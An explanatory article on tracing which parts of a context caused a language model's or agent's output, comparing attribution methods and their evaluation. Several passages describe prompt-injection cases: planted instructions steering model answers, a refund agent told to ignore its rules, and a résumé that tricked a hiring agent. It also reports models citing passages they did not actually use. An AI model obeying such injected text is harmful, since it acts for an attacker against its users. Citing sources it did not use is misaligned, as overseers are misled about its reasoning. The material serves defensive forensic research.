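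This divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any one token. If deleting a sentence lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to one in ten billion, leave-one-out adds 23 to the score, while ARC-JSD adds at most 0.69. A single unusual name therefore can't dominate the score for a long response. But the score is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish text that supports the response from text that opposes it, and it doesn't correct for duplicates. If the only options are to recommend the chair or not, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.018, so ARC-JSD selects C as the most relevant note.

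ARC-JSD identified the correct sentence about 10.7% more often on average than earlier methods, including MIRAGE and ContextCite, in tests on four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A sentence counted as correct if the dataset marked it as the evidence for the answer, so this too is largely a test of corroboration.

Li and colleagues also report speedups of up to three times, but their estimate of ContextCite's computation looks wrong. The estimate grows with the square of the number of deletions and doesn't depend on the length of the context, although each run processes about half of the context. The MuSiQue contexts in their tests average 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs about 95 runs on nearly the full text. ContextCite's random deletions are equivalent to 128 full runs if it uses 256 of them, or 16 if it uses 32. By this count, ARC-JSD needs about a quarter less computation than ContextCite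 with 256 deletions and six times as much as ContextCite with 32.

The researchers then applied the same measure inside the model. They used a technique called the logit lens to convert the output of each attention head and each layer into next-token probabilities, and compared these with and without the top-ranked sentence. The components with the largest divergence respond most to the sentence. This shows where in the model the information has an effect, but ablation had already identified the sentence before this step.

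### Access, memory and closed models

| Method | What the analyst needs from the model | Computation for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| MIRAGE | Weights | Two forward passes, and one backward pass per selected token |
| AT2 | Attention weights or the internal states behind them | Under half a forward pass, after training |
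| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 30 runs on 40% of the context |
| ARC-JSD | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | One run per sentence, plus one |

Gradient methods need extra memory because the intermediate results of the forward pass must be kept until the backward pass has used them, and memory can run out on long agent histories. They are also slow. In the timings for AT2, a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass. At that rate, even 20 steps of integrated gradients, each with a forward and a backward pass, take about as long as 100 forward passes, or about three times ContextCite's minimum.

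Storing every attention weight can take even more memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and a complete table of their weights for 30,000 tokens would fill about 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Modern software avoids building this table. Attribution needs only the rows for the response, about 6 gigabytes for 100 tokens, and AT2 can recompute them from the model's internal states. For a context of 30,000 tokens, average attention used 74.8 gigabytes of graphics memory in total, while AttnTrace used 39.9 because it processes only part of the context at a time.

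Commercial services generally don't reveal weights or attention, so Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to analyse responses from closed models. In one test, planted instructions in the MuSiQue documents controlled GPT-5's answer 60% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to zero, and reduced the rate for Claude Haiku 3.5 from 59% to 3%. These ablations show that a small open model can find the cause of a much larger model's output. But each planted instruction contained the answer it told the model to give, so any model that processes the instruction and the response together can easily connect them. A saved note that makes an assistant slightly more likely to recommend expensive furniture may share no words with the recommendation, and a different model might not give the note the same weight.

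## How attribution scores are tested and where they fail

Researchers mostly evaluate attribution methods with one of four tests, and a good result means something different in each.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked sources | The output depended on these sources as a group | Whether each one mattered, and whether others did |
| Predict unseen ablations | The scores can rank contexts with many sources missing | What happens after a small change to the actual context |
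| Recover a planted cause | The method finds a cause that the experimenters know | Whether it finds weaker, ordinary causes |
| Match human labels | The top sources look relevant to people | Whether the model used them |

A test can also count a correct attribution as a mistake. The small model that refused to summarise the Tupper Lake article would have refused even without the planted text, so a method that ranked one of the article's own sentences first may have been right. Experimenters need to confirm that planted text changed the output before they score methods on finding it.

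### From removal to cause

Much of the evidence for attribution methods depends on one argument with five premises, which concludes that a passage caused the output because removing the passage changed the output.

1. The output was less likely after the analyst removed the passage.
2. The drop was larger than chance variation would produce.
3. The edit took away the passage's information and changed nothing else that matters.
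4. The model treats the edited context like ordinary input, so its behaviour there shows what it would have done without the passage.
5. A passage caused an output if the output would have been less likely without it.

The first premise is a measurement. The second is easy to satisfy when the analyst scores a fixed response, because the same input gives a nearly identical log-probability every time, but harder when the analyst has to count sampled responses. The third and fourth are assumptions about the edit.

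Attribution scores can use a broad definition of a cause, counting any part of the context whose removal makes the response less likely. If the context includes the instruction "Answer in English", removing it might make the exact English wording of a response much less likely. The instruction would then count as a cause of every claim in the response, even though this wouldn't help someone investigating a false claim. Choosing a narrower target, such as a false date in the response, removes most of these background causes.

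The argument also can't run in reverse, as the duplicate notes A and B show.

### Whether the edited text is still ordinary input

A model may never have seen an article with half its sentences missing, and might behave oddly when given one. Wang and colleagues note that the probability of a response is noisy and depends on other factors, such as context length. If so, the fourth premise fails, and some of the measured effect comes from the editing itself.

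This problem is more serious for some edits than for others. Removing one of ten retrieved pages leaves a context that the search software could easily have supplied. ContextCite deletes sentences at random, which leaves pronouns that refer to people in the missing sentences.

One result suggests that context length alone may not matter much. Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one, three, five or ten retrieved passages per question and estimated how often its claims came from memory. The rates were 9.1%, 9.3%, 8.2% and 7.7%, and the differences were within the margin of error. But every passage was intact, so this doesn't show how the model would handle a passage with sentences missing.

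There is also evidence that larger models detect edits. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false year 2029 from the edited passages, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It flagged dates this way in 43 answers when they were moved by 2 to 5 years, 140 when they were moved by 18 to 40 years, and 193 when they were moved by more than a century. The 7-billion-parameter model did so only twice with the smallest changes. These edits replaced facts instead of deleting them, but the results suggest that artificial contexts may become less reliable as models improve. The best response is to prefer small removals that leave natural text, and to compare each with the removal of something irrelevant.

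### Judging removal methods by removal

The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score both measure the effects of removing sources. Trinh and colleagues object that a method can therefore do well on both and still give misleading scores when the model has already learned a passage's content in training. For instance, no method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks sources by that same drop.

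This circularity is harmless if the user only cares about the effect of removal. An operator who plans to delete a memory entry wants to know what deleting it will do. A method that predicts unseen deletions badly will still fail the test. The circularity becomes a problem when researchers treat a good result as evidence of something broader, such as where an answer came from.

Trinh and colleagues' own test measures how much of the accuracy gained from the context depends on the top-ranked passages. This is closer to the user's task, but the test still removes passages, so it has the same circularity.

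Its results can also be erratic. For Llama-3-8B, removing the passage that TracLLM ranked first eliminated 75% of the gain, while removing the top two eliminated only 38%. The second passage may have misled the model on some questions, but rounding may also explain the difference. For three of the four methods, all of the Llama-3-8B figures are multiples of 12.5%, to within rounding. This suggests that they were calculated from small, rounded differences in accuracy, where a change of one unit moves the result by 12.5 points.

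Abbas and colleagues replaced facts in the passages with false ones instead of deleting text. They then measured how well ten methods, applied to the same claims, could tell whether a value came from the passages or from the model's memory. The table shows average scores over six models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the method measures | Average score |
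|---|---|
| How the model's prediction of the disputed value changes without the context | 0.79 |
| How the probability of the whole sentence changes without the context | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which was tested only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507 with 64 deletions at deciding whether a fact came from the passages or from training, no better than guessing. A method can therefore predict the effects of deletion well and still be useless for this task.

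The best methods fail differently because they detect whether the model could produce a value from memory, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of these cases, so assuming that the answers came from memory would usually be wrong. These methods also have to be given the disputed word. Scoring every number in an answer and taking the most suspicious one instead lowered the result for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

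### What human labels and planted causes leave out

When people judge whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory, they seem to rely partly on whether it is plausible. In a study by Abbas and colleagues, three graduate students judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. When a majority of the students agreed on a source, their choice matched the automatic label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students chose memory although the model had given the false value from the passages. A reader would probably also blame the model when Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, although it had copied the date correctly from an edited passage.

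Human judgement is still a useful check on an experiment, even if it is a poor record of what caused an output. In an earlier round, people disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of these disagreements came from a mistake in the experiment, which had left the passage titles unedited.

Comparing citations with labels also requires a rule for what counts as a match. *ProvenAI* reports results for exact matches between document titles and for a looser rule that requires an overlap of at least 0.34. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both titles. "2016 Summer Olympics" and "2020 Summer Olympics" have an overlap of 0.5, so an answer that cites the wrong Games would count as correct under the looser rule.

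Testing with planted text doesn't require anyone to judge which passages are relevant, and attribution methods usually find the text that was planted. *TracLLM*, for example, found 89% of the false texts that one attack added to the documents for Natural Questions. The objection to this test is that planted text is stronger and more isolated than ordinary sentences, each of which may make a conclusion only slightly more likely.

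A weaker test changes one date in ordinary passages. Methods that remove or isolate passages did little better than guessing there, though the comparison is loose because the task was to determine whether the context supplied the date, not which passage did. Real incidents can also serve as tests. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit, and TracLLM identified the joke. But this was also a strange claim with one obvious source. Success rates for planted text are probably best read as an upper limit on success rates for ordinary causes. Text written to mislead a model can also distort the scores themselves.

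### How stable the scores are

For each of four methods, Trinh and colleagues compared the passage ranking for Llama-3-8B with the ranking for a version they had fine-tuned on the source documents of half the passages. Their measure of overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.36 and 0.43. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the two models' rankings had very little in common.

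The researchers count this as a failure because they think a passage that contributes to an answer should get credit whether or not the model has already learned its content. But fine-tuning may have changed which passages affected the output, in which case the scores should have changed too. Either way, an attribution made with one version of a model may not hold for the next.

Some variation in scores comes from the method, because ContextCite chooses its deletions at random and its weights vary with the random seed. In the chair example, notes A and B each have a true weight of 2. With 32 deletions, the standard error is about 0.35, so about 95% of runs would give A a weight between 1.3 and 2.7. With 256 deletions, the standard error falls to about 0.13. But because the true weights are equal, chance decides which note ranks first in both cases, and an operator who deleted only the top-ranked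 note would be choosing between A and B at random.

The output can also change after a minor edit to the context. When Wallat and colleagues made small changes to a set of retrieved documents and asked the same question again, the statement they were tracking reappeared in only 63% to 70% of cases. If an analyst removes a passage and the statement disappears from one new response, the removal may not be the cause.

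The wording around the documents can also affect the results. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Document order can change scores too. When Nematov and colleagues tested two matching documents, whichever came first got more credit.

Results also depend on how both the context and the output are divided. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, scoring only the disputed value instead of its whole sentence raised the result from 0.67 to 0.79. A sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one contains the value, so the others mostly add noise.

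### Whether models cite what they used

A model's citation is its own account of where a statement came from, and researchers have tested this account in several ways. Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, which was trained to answer from documents. They took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document for the phrase, they interpreted this as a sign that it was matching words to find a source for an answer it already had.

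This happened in 12% of cases when a random document was altered, 57% when the document was one the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

The 57% therefore applies to documents altered to attract a citation, and is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the citations it counts may also be faithful, since the altered document did contain the phrase and the model may have read it there. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text didn't change how the model produced its answer, and that confirming this would require looking inside the model.

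Abbas and colleagues' substitution test gives lower rates. At their default setting, the share of checkable claims that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. For example, when the researchers changed a date to 1952 in the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages.

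Four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did about as well as guessing at detecting these cases. The researchers conclude that such checks can't work, because a model that answers from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary documents, where memory and passage give the same date, but it doesn't explain the experiment's result. Qwen2.5-7B took 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the date it gave, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch. The checkers were apparently also bad at comparing dates.

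*How Do LLMs Cite?* investigates what inside Llama-3.1-8B causes it to cite. The researchers ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

The model's choice to cite or not depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the most influential. Amplifying by 20% the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that the choice to cite is partly independent of how the model finds the answer.

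The evidence comes from one small model answering single-fact questions, and amplifying the same components helped much less on harder questions. On HotpotQA, it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. Still, together with the substitution test, this evidence is a good reason to treat a model's citation as a suggestion about which passage to test.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

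Some limits on attribution are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study questions such as whether slightly increasing one input would raise a model's output. They consider methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
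- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and the standard Shapley method for explaining models, SHAP, have both.

Two models with one input each show the difficulty. As the input goes from its baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises to 2 halfway and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both models, but increasing the input slightly further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

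The theorem extends this to almost any question about how the output behaves near the actual input. It assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range in question, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, as most neural networks could. For any two behaviours within the range, there are then models that differ in exactly this way but receive the same score. The proof leaves each function alone inside the range and reshapes it outside until the scores match. As a result, any rule that infers the behaviour from the score must satisfy

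specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where these are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours. Flipping a coin also gives a total of 1.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be informative for the models people train in practice. But in experiments with small neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients, which are provably reliable for small enough changes, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, none of the methods did much better than guessing.

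The theorem doesn't apply directly to deleting passages, because it requires inputs that can take more than a few values and a passage is either present or absent. If there is only one passage, a complete score is the effect of deleting it. The same kind of ambiguity returns when there are several. For example, if two passages each have a Shapley value of 2, deleting one of them could lower the logit by 0, 2 or 4.

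Direct ablation escapes the theorem because it observes the behaviour in question instead of inferring it from a summary. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that testing the model at enough points always works if its output can't change too abruptly. Let L be the steepest possible slope, δ the range to check and ε the smallest change that matters. The chance of missing such a change after n tests of one input is

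(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With a slope of 1 and a range of 0.05, five tests miss a change of 0.01 about 8% of the time. In the paper's example with ten inputs, similar reliability takes about 20,000 tests.

The effect of deleting one particular passage is much easier to check, since one run is enough to score the only alternative. Checking every combination of passages quickly becomes unmanageable. The theorem also does not cover whether the text still reads naturally after a deletion, so direct ablation still depends on the premises about the edit.

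*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information. One good model might rely on the first of two such features and an equally good model on the second. A ranking that places one feature above the other and matches each model must then change its order from one model to the next. The paper's examples are statistical models such as boosted decision trees. An analyst explaining one fixed language model doesn't need scores that hold for other models, but an analyst who uses a proxy model to choose between two passages that repeat each other could pick the wrong one, because the proxy may not rely on the same passage as the language model.

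### Checking one attribution

A user who has a single attribution and wants to know whether to trust it can test it by regeneration.

1. Decide in advance what to count, such as whether the assistant recommends the chair.
2. Generate at least 20 new responses from the full context. Use random sampling, because a deterministic setting may return the same response every time.
3. Remove the suspected passage, or several passages if they seem to repeat each other, and generate the same number.
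4. Restore the text, remove a random source of about the same length, and generate again. Repeat this with several random sources, in case one of them happens to matter.
5. Report the difference between the rates in steps 3 and 4, with an interval.

Removing random passages shows how much of the change comes from shortening the context. Suppose ContextCite gives notes A and B weights of about 2 each, so the user removes both. The assistant recommends the chair in 15 of 20 responses with the full context, in 1 of 20 without A and B, and in 14 of 20 without an irrelevant note as long as A and B combined. The last two rates differ by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 36 to 81 by Newcombe's method, which builds on the Wilson interval and works better than the usual formula when a rate is close to zero. Even the low end is a large effect, so the two notes together very probably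 mattered. Removing A alone would show no clear difference, so the user should repeat that test with B absent before deciding that A is irrelevant.

If the software provides log-probabilities, the user can compare the suspected passage with 19 random passages of similar length in only 21 runs. An irrelevant passage would have the largest effect of the 20 about one time in 20. The test isn't fair if the user picked the passage because it had the highest leave-one-out score, since it would then rank first automatically. The user should instead reorder the other passages, reword the question, and check whether the passage still ranks first. Testing every passage creates a similar problem, because if all 98 sentences of an article were irrelevant, about five would still pass a test at the 95% level.

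When a method uses random deletions, the user should also rerun the attribution with several new seeds and report the range of scores for each leading passage. If the ranges for two passages overlap heavily, as they would for A and B, the scores give no reason to delete one before the other.

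## Tracing an agent's action back through its history

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and decides what to do next. The ordered record of this work is its trajectory, and each step or item in the record is a component. Later components can be responses to earlier ones, so removing one may change those that follow. In question answering, removing one of ten retrieved pages leaves the other nine unchanged, because they weren't written in response to it.

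Most components of an agent's trajectory exist because of earlier ones. A page of search results is there because the agent ran a search, which it did because of something in the user's request or in a saved note. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the usual treatment of a context as a flat set of documents. Deleting one component from a trajectory can leave behind text that the agent would not have written without it.

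### Direct effects and effects through the agent's own reasoning

Suppose the assistant reads note A, writes a plan that favours the chair because an earlier expensive purchase proved worthwhile, and then recommends the chair. The probability of that recommendation depends on the assistant's context when it decides.

| In the context | Logit | Probability of recommending |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.119 |
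| note only | 1 | 0.731 |
| plan only | 2 | 0.881 |
| note and plan | 2 | 0.881 |

A leave-one-out score measures a component's direct effect, which is the change in the action's probability when the analyst removes the component but keeps everything the agent wrote afterwards. The note's direct effect is zero because the plan, which the analyst keeps, already contains what the assistant took from the note.

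Without the note, however, the assistant might have written a different plan. Suppose it writes the favourable plan 90% of the time with the note and 10% of the time without it. Otherwise it plans to look for something cheaper, and then recommends the chair with probability 0.119. If the analyst deletes the note and has the assistant write a new plan, the probability that it recommends the chair falls from about 0.80 to 0.20. This drop is the note's total effect, and all of it is mediated, meaning that it passes through the plan.

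The two effects can have opposite signs. A warning about money might directly make the assistant less likely to recommend the chair, but also lead it to find a discount that makes the chair look like a bargain.

Which effect matters depends on what the operator can change. Someone deciding whether to delete the note before the next session needs the total effect, because the assistant will then write a new plan. A filter that removes suspicious text just before a payment can only change the direct effect. If the agent has already copied a malicious instruction into its plan, removing the original message may not change what the agent does.

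### Running the agent again from one step

To measure an event's total effect, the analyst has to regenerate the later steps. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a family of methods that do this. The analyst deletes, replaces or neutralises the event, then re-executes everything after it. The survey defines the event's effect as the difference in outcome between this run and the original.

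One such method comes from Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*. It works as follows:

1. Restore the exact state before step k, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
2. Make one change. The analyst can have the model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, choosing a new action at every later step.
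4. Repeat this many times and report how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

Deleting note A and letting the assistant write a new plan edits the history. To find the step responsible for a failure, however, Shah uses the first kind of change, which only resamples the agent's choice. If the failure usually disappears when the agent chooses again at step k, the outcome was not yet determined at that step.

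Redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones, which complicates attribution. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it and then issues the refund. It wrongly decides to refund 30% of the time, and did so in the run under investigation. Replaying from the decision lowers the rate of wrong refunds from 100% to 30%. Replaying from the lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the decision again, so the size of the effect doesn't distinguish the two steps. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Replaying from the final step doesn't prevent the refund, so the rule selects the decision.

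A weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on the number of replays. If the agent abandons the refund at the final step 2% of the time, 20 replays from that step will probably include no such case, and the rule will select the decision. About 20 of 1,000 replays would include one, which is enough to show a clear effect, so the rule would select the final step instead. Requiring a minimum effect size as well would be sensible.

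The rule also identifies a decision, not the text that led to it. In Shah's demonstration, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The software identifies the step where the agent decided to comply and displays the context at that step, where a person can see the instruction. To test whether the instruction caused the decision, an analyst would have to remove it and replay the run from that step.

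Some failures require two mistakes. Shah built an artificial process in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so both do 9% of the time. Replaying from the first step redraws both and has an effect of 0.91, while replaying from the second redraws only the second and has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total. Shah therefore also computes Shapley values, treating each step as either held at its original action or redrawn. The exact value is 0.455 for each step. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

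These checks show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but they don't show how well the method finds causes in real agents, because the validation used only artificial processes and the demonstrations used simulated tools. Real tools would also be a problem because replaying a refund, for example, could send the money again.

Other approaches change the content of a step. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which studies false statements by scientific agents, keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits the false content and regenerates what follows. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns the remaining steps with each, and counts the step as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. This is useful for repair, but it counts steps as responsible too easily, because a good correction late in the run can undo a mistake made much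 earlier. It will also count more steps as responsible as the software tries more corrections.

Faithful replay is also difficult. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists several obstacles, including random sampling by the model, changes in outside services and noise in the computing environment. Shah notes that the outputs of hosted models can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness, and reports how often a replay reproduces the original action instead of assuming that it will. Replay was exact for a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

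The other obstacle is computation. Kang, Cha and Weon (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* that it grows in proportion to the number of candidate events. Replaying a 20-step trajectory 20 times from each step would take 400 partial runs, each with its own model and tool calls.

### Revealing the history one component at a time

Qian and colleagues avoid replay by scoring the original action against shorter versions of the original history. Their method has two stages. In the first, the analyst shows the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and records the log-probability of the action each time. A component's temporal gain is the increase when it first appears:

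gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Scoring the action after each component of the history takes little computation. Each version of the history extends the one before it, so the software can process the history just once.

In the example with the plan, again using logits, the note has a temporal gain of 3 and the plan a gain of 1. Their leave-one-out scores are 0 and 1. The note's gain is higher than its leave-one-out score because the gain is measured before the plan appears and makes the note redundant.

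The same thing happens with duplicates. If the three notes appear in the order C, A, B, the logit goes from −2 to −3 with C, rises to 1 with A, and doesn't change with B. The gains are −1 for C, 4 for A and 0 for B, so the first duplicate gets all the credit. With the two memos about the Heron team, which work only together, the second would get all the credit. Temporal gain is a source's credit in one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over.

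For an agent, there is a good argument for using the actual order. If A was in the context when the agent wrote B, then A came first causally as well as in time. But memory software often loads several notes at once, in an order that may reflect only a search ranking. If that ranking put B before A, B would get the 4.

Temporal gain also isn't a total effect, because it skips the steps between the component and the action. Suppose an agent needs three searches to find a supplier and then places an order. Right after the user's request, the model can't guess the supplier's name, so the order is very unlikely and the request may get little credit. With replay, the agent could run the searches and reach the order. *Before the Fall* applies replay to agents' failures. It lets the agent continue from a given point in the trajectory and compares the failure rate with the rate from a fresh start.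 This separates tasks that the agent usually fails from runs that went wrong along the way.

The second stage of Qian and colleagues' method scores each sentence in the components with the highest gains by adding its drop and hold scores. The context for this stage ends at the component being examined, so it leaves out later copies and restatements. In the order C, A, B, deleting A therefore lowers the logit by 4 instead of 0. An earlier copy would still hide the effect.

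The highest gain often belongs to something the agent wrote. In one of the researchers' cases, a delivery agent moved a package from the front door to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm. The top component was the step in which the agent retrieved and updated its memory, and within that step the fields for high risk and heavy rain scored highest. In another case, a fitness coach recommended gentle exercises after the user reported a knee injury, and the top component was the coach's earlier reply switching to a safer programme. In both cases the user's message presumably caused the agent's step, so an analyst tracing the decision to its origin would have to repeat the attribution with that step as the target.

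### The test on eight trajectories

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories, three involving memory and five involving tools. They designed seven, including one in which a frugal assistant recommends an expensive chair, and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced all the trajectories and computed the probabilities, so the scores describe the model that took the actions.

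Five annotators independently marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each final action. The researchers kept only the sentences all five marked. Hit@k is the share of cases in which a method's top k sentences include at least one of these.

| Method for scoring sentences | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus hold | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
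| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Gradient | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These numbers come from very few cases. The first three rows are consistent with 18 scored components, with drop plus hold getting 17 right and the next two methods 15 each. A lead of two components could easily be chance. The gradient method ran out of memory on long trajectories, so its row includes only the cases it completed and isn't directly comparable with the others. Its score of 0.700 would fit 7 out of 10.

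The table also covers only the second stage. All four methods scored sentences within components that temporal gain had already selected, so the results don't measure whether it selected the right ones. As in other tests against human labels, methods score well by agreeing with what looks relevant, and requiring all five annotators to agree probably limited the labels to the most obvious sentences.

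The case from GAIA shows how such a trace can still help. The agent had to identify the country of a particular article. It searched the web several times and wrongly answered Belarus. The first page of search results had the highest gain. It listed a title about Belarusian nation-building and a "BELARUSIAN" label, but nothing on the page showed that the entry met the question's conditions, and the agent had said several times that it didn't know the answer. The trace gives a developer a specific page to remove in a replay.

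*AgentDoG* (2026) uses the same two stages with a different model. Its attributions come mainly from a 4-billion-parameter guard model that the researchers trained to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. In one example, a recruitment agent scheduled an interview after reading a job applicant's résumé, which contained an instruction implying that the candidate had passed the screening. The top components were the agent's step of opening the file and the text of the résumé. This explanation is plausible, but a model trained to notice planted instructions may react to them more strongly than the agent did.

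### A benchmark of 1,351 trajectories

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, from researchers at Huawei, provides a much larger test. It collects 1,351 trajectories from three existing benchmarks of agents under attack. The action to be explained served the user's task in 409 trajectories, was unsafe in 532 and was a refusal in 410. In each trajectory, one earlier component is labelled as the primary cause. The researchers scored 1,349 trajectories with leave-one-out and with temporal gain, which they call incremental attribution. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first.

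| Target | Leave-one-out | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Action serving the task | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| Unsafe action | 0.541 | 0.341 |
| Refusal | 0.697 | 0.154 |
| All | 0.537 | 0.369 |

The paper states that actions serving the task are consistently easier to attribute, but for leave-one-out they are the hardest. It also separates trajectories in which the labelled cause came immediately before the target from those in which it came earlier. The last row below combines the figures for these two groups.

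| Target | Leave-one-out, just before | Leave-one-out, earlier | Temporal gain, just before | Temporal gain, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action serving the task | 1.000 | 0.120 | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| Unsafe action | 0.852 | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.301 |
| Refusal | 0.946 | 0.446 | 0.180 | 0.127 |
| All | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Leave-one-out's overall lead comes entirely from the 511 trajectories in which the cause came just before the target. In the other 838, the two methods did about equally well, and both ranked the wrong component first more than two-thirds of the time. Always choosing the last component before the target would score 0.379 overall, slightly better than temporal gain. The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because the only candidates in those 117 trajectories were the system's instructions and the user's request.

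The distinction between direct and total effects probably explains why the methods' ranking reverses on actions that serve the task. For these actions, the label is typically the user's request. The agent may have restated the request in its reasoning and tool calls before acting, so deleting the original changes little, as with the note and the plan. This would account for the 0.120. Temporal gain measures the request's influence before any restatement exists.

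When the labelled cause came just before a refusal, temporal gain ranked it first only 18% of the time. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by its rank) was 0.554, however, so it was usually second when it wasn't first. This may be because an earlier message that introduces the subject already makes the wording of the refusal much more likely, which leaves a smaller gain for the request that the agent refused.

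Some unsafe actions also have labels for a chain of further components. An attack chain contains the steps that spread the attacker's influence, such as a series of messages that build up a false pretext. An execution chain contains the steps through which the agent carried out the harm. On average across the three sources, leave-one-out placed 77% of the execution steps in its top three, compared with 42% for temporal gain. Temporal gain did better on attack steps, placing 37% in its top three, compared with 23% for leave-one-out. This fits the same explanation, since execution steps usually affect the action directly, while attack steps work through what the agent does next.

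The pattern for attack steps differs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in data from outside sources. On the 30 relevant trajectories, temporal gain placed none of the attack steps in its top three. The benchmark's trajectories with unsafe actions average only nine components, so a random ranking would have done better.

### Labels written by a language model, and the single cause

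The paper names neither the model that computed these probabilities nor the models that produced the trajectories. If they were different, the scoring model was only a proxy for the models that produced the trajectories, and some of the errors may come from that mismatch. A benchmark of this kind would be more informative if it gave separate results for trajectories that the scoring model produced itself.

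The labels are another source of uncertainty. A language model helped to write them, software checked their format and order, and a language model reviewed their content. Labels that failed went back to a language model for repair. The paper lists human review among its contributions, but its description of the validation procedure includes no human step. The paper also notes that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations.

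Language models have a poor record at this kind of judgement. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% at identifying the faulty step in Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, and *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10%. Labelling the Huawei trajectories may be easier, because a planted attack is often conspicuous. But without measuring how often the labels agree with people's judgements or with replays, it is hard to know how many of a method's apparent errors are errors in the labels.

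Even a perfect label may identify a different kind of effect from the one a method measures. The researchers define the primary cause as the root cause, which suggests a total effect, whereas leave-one-out measures a direct one. A score of 0.120 for distant requests therefore shows that direct effects are a poor guide to root causes when the agent restates its instructions, not that leave-one-out fails to measure direct effects.

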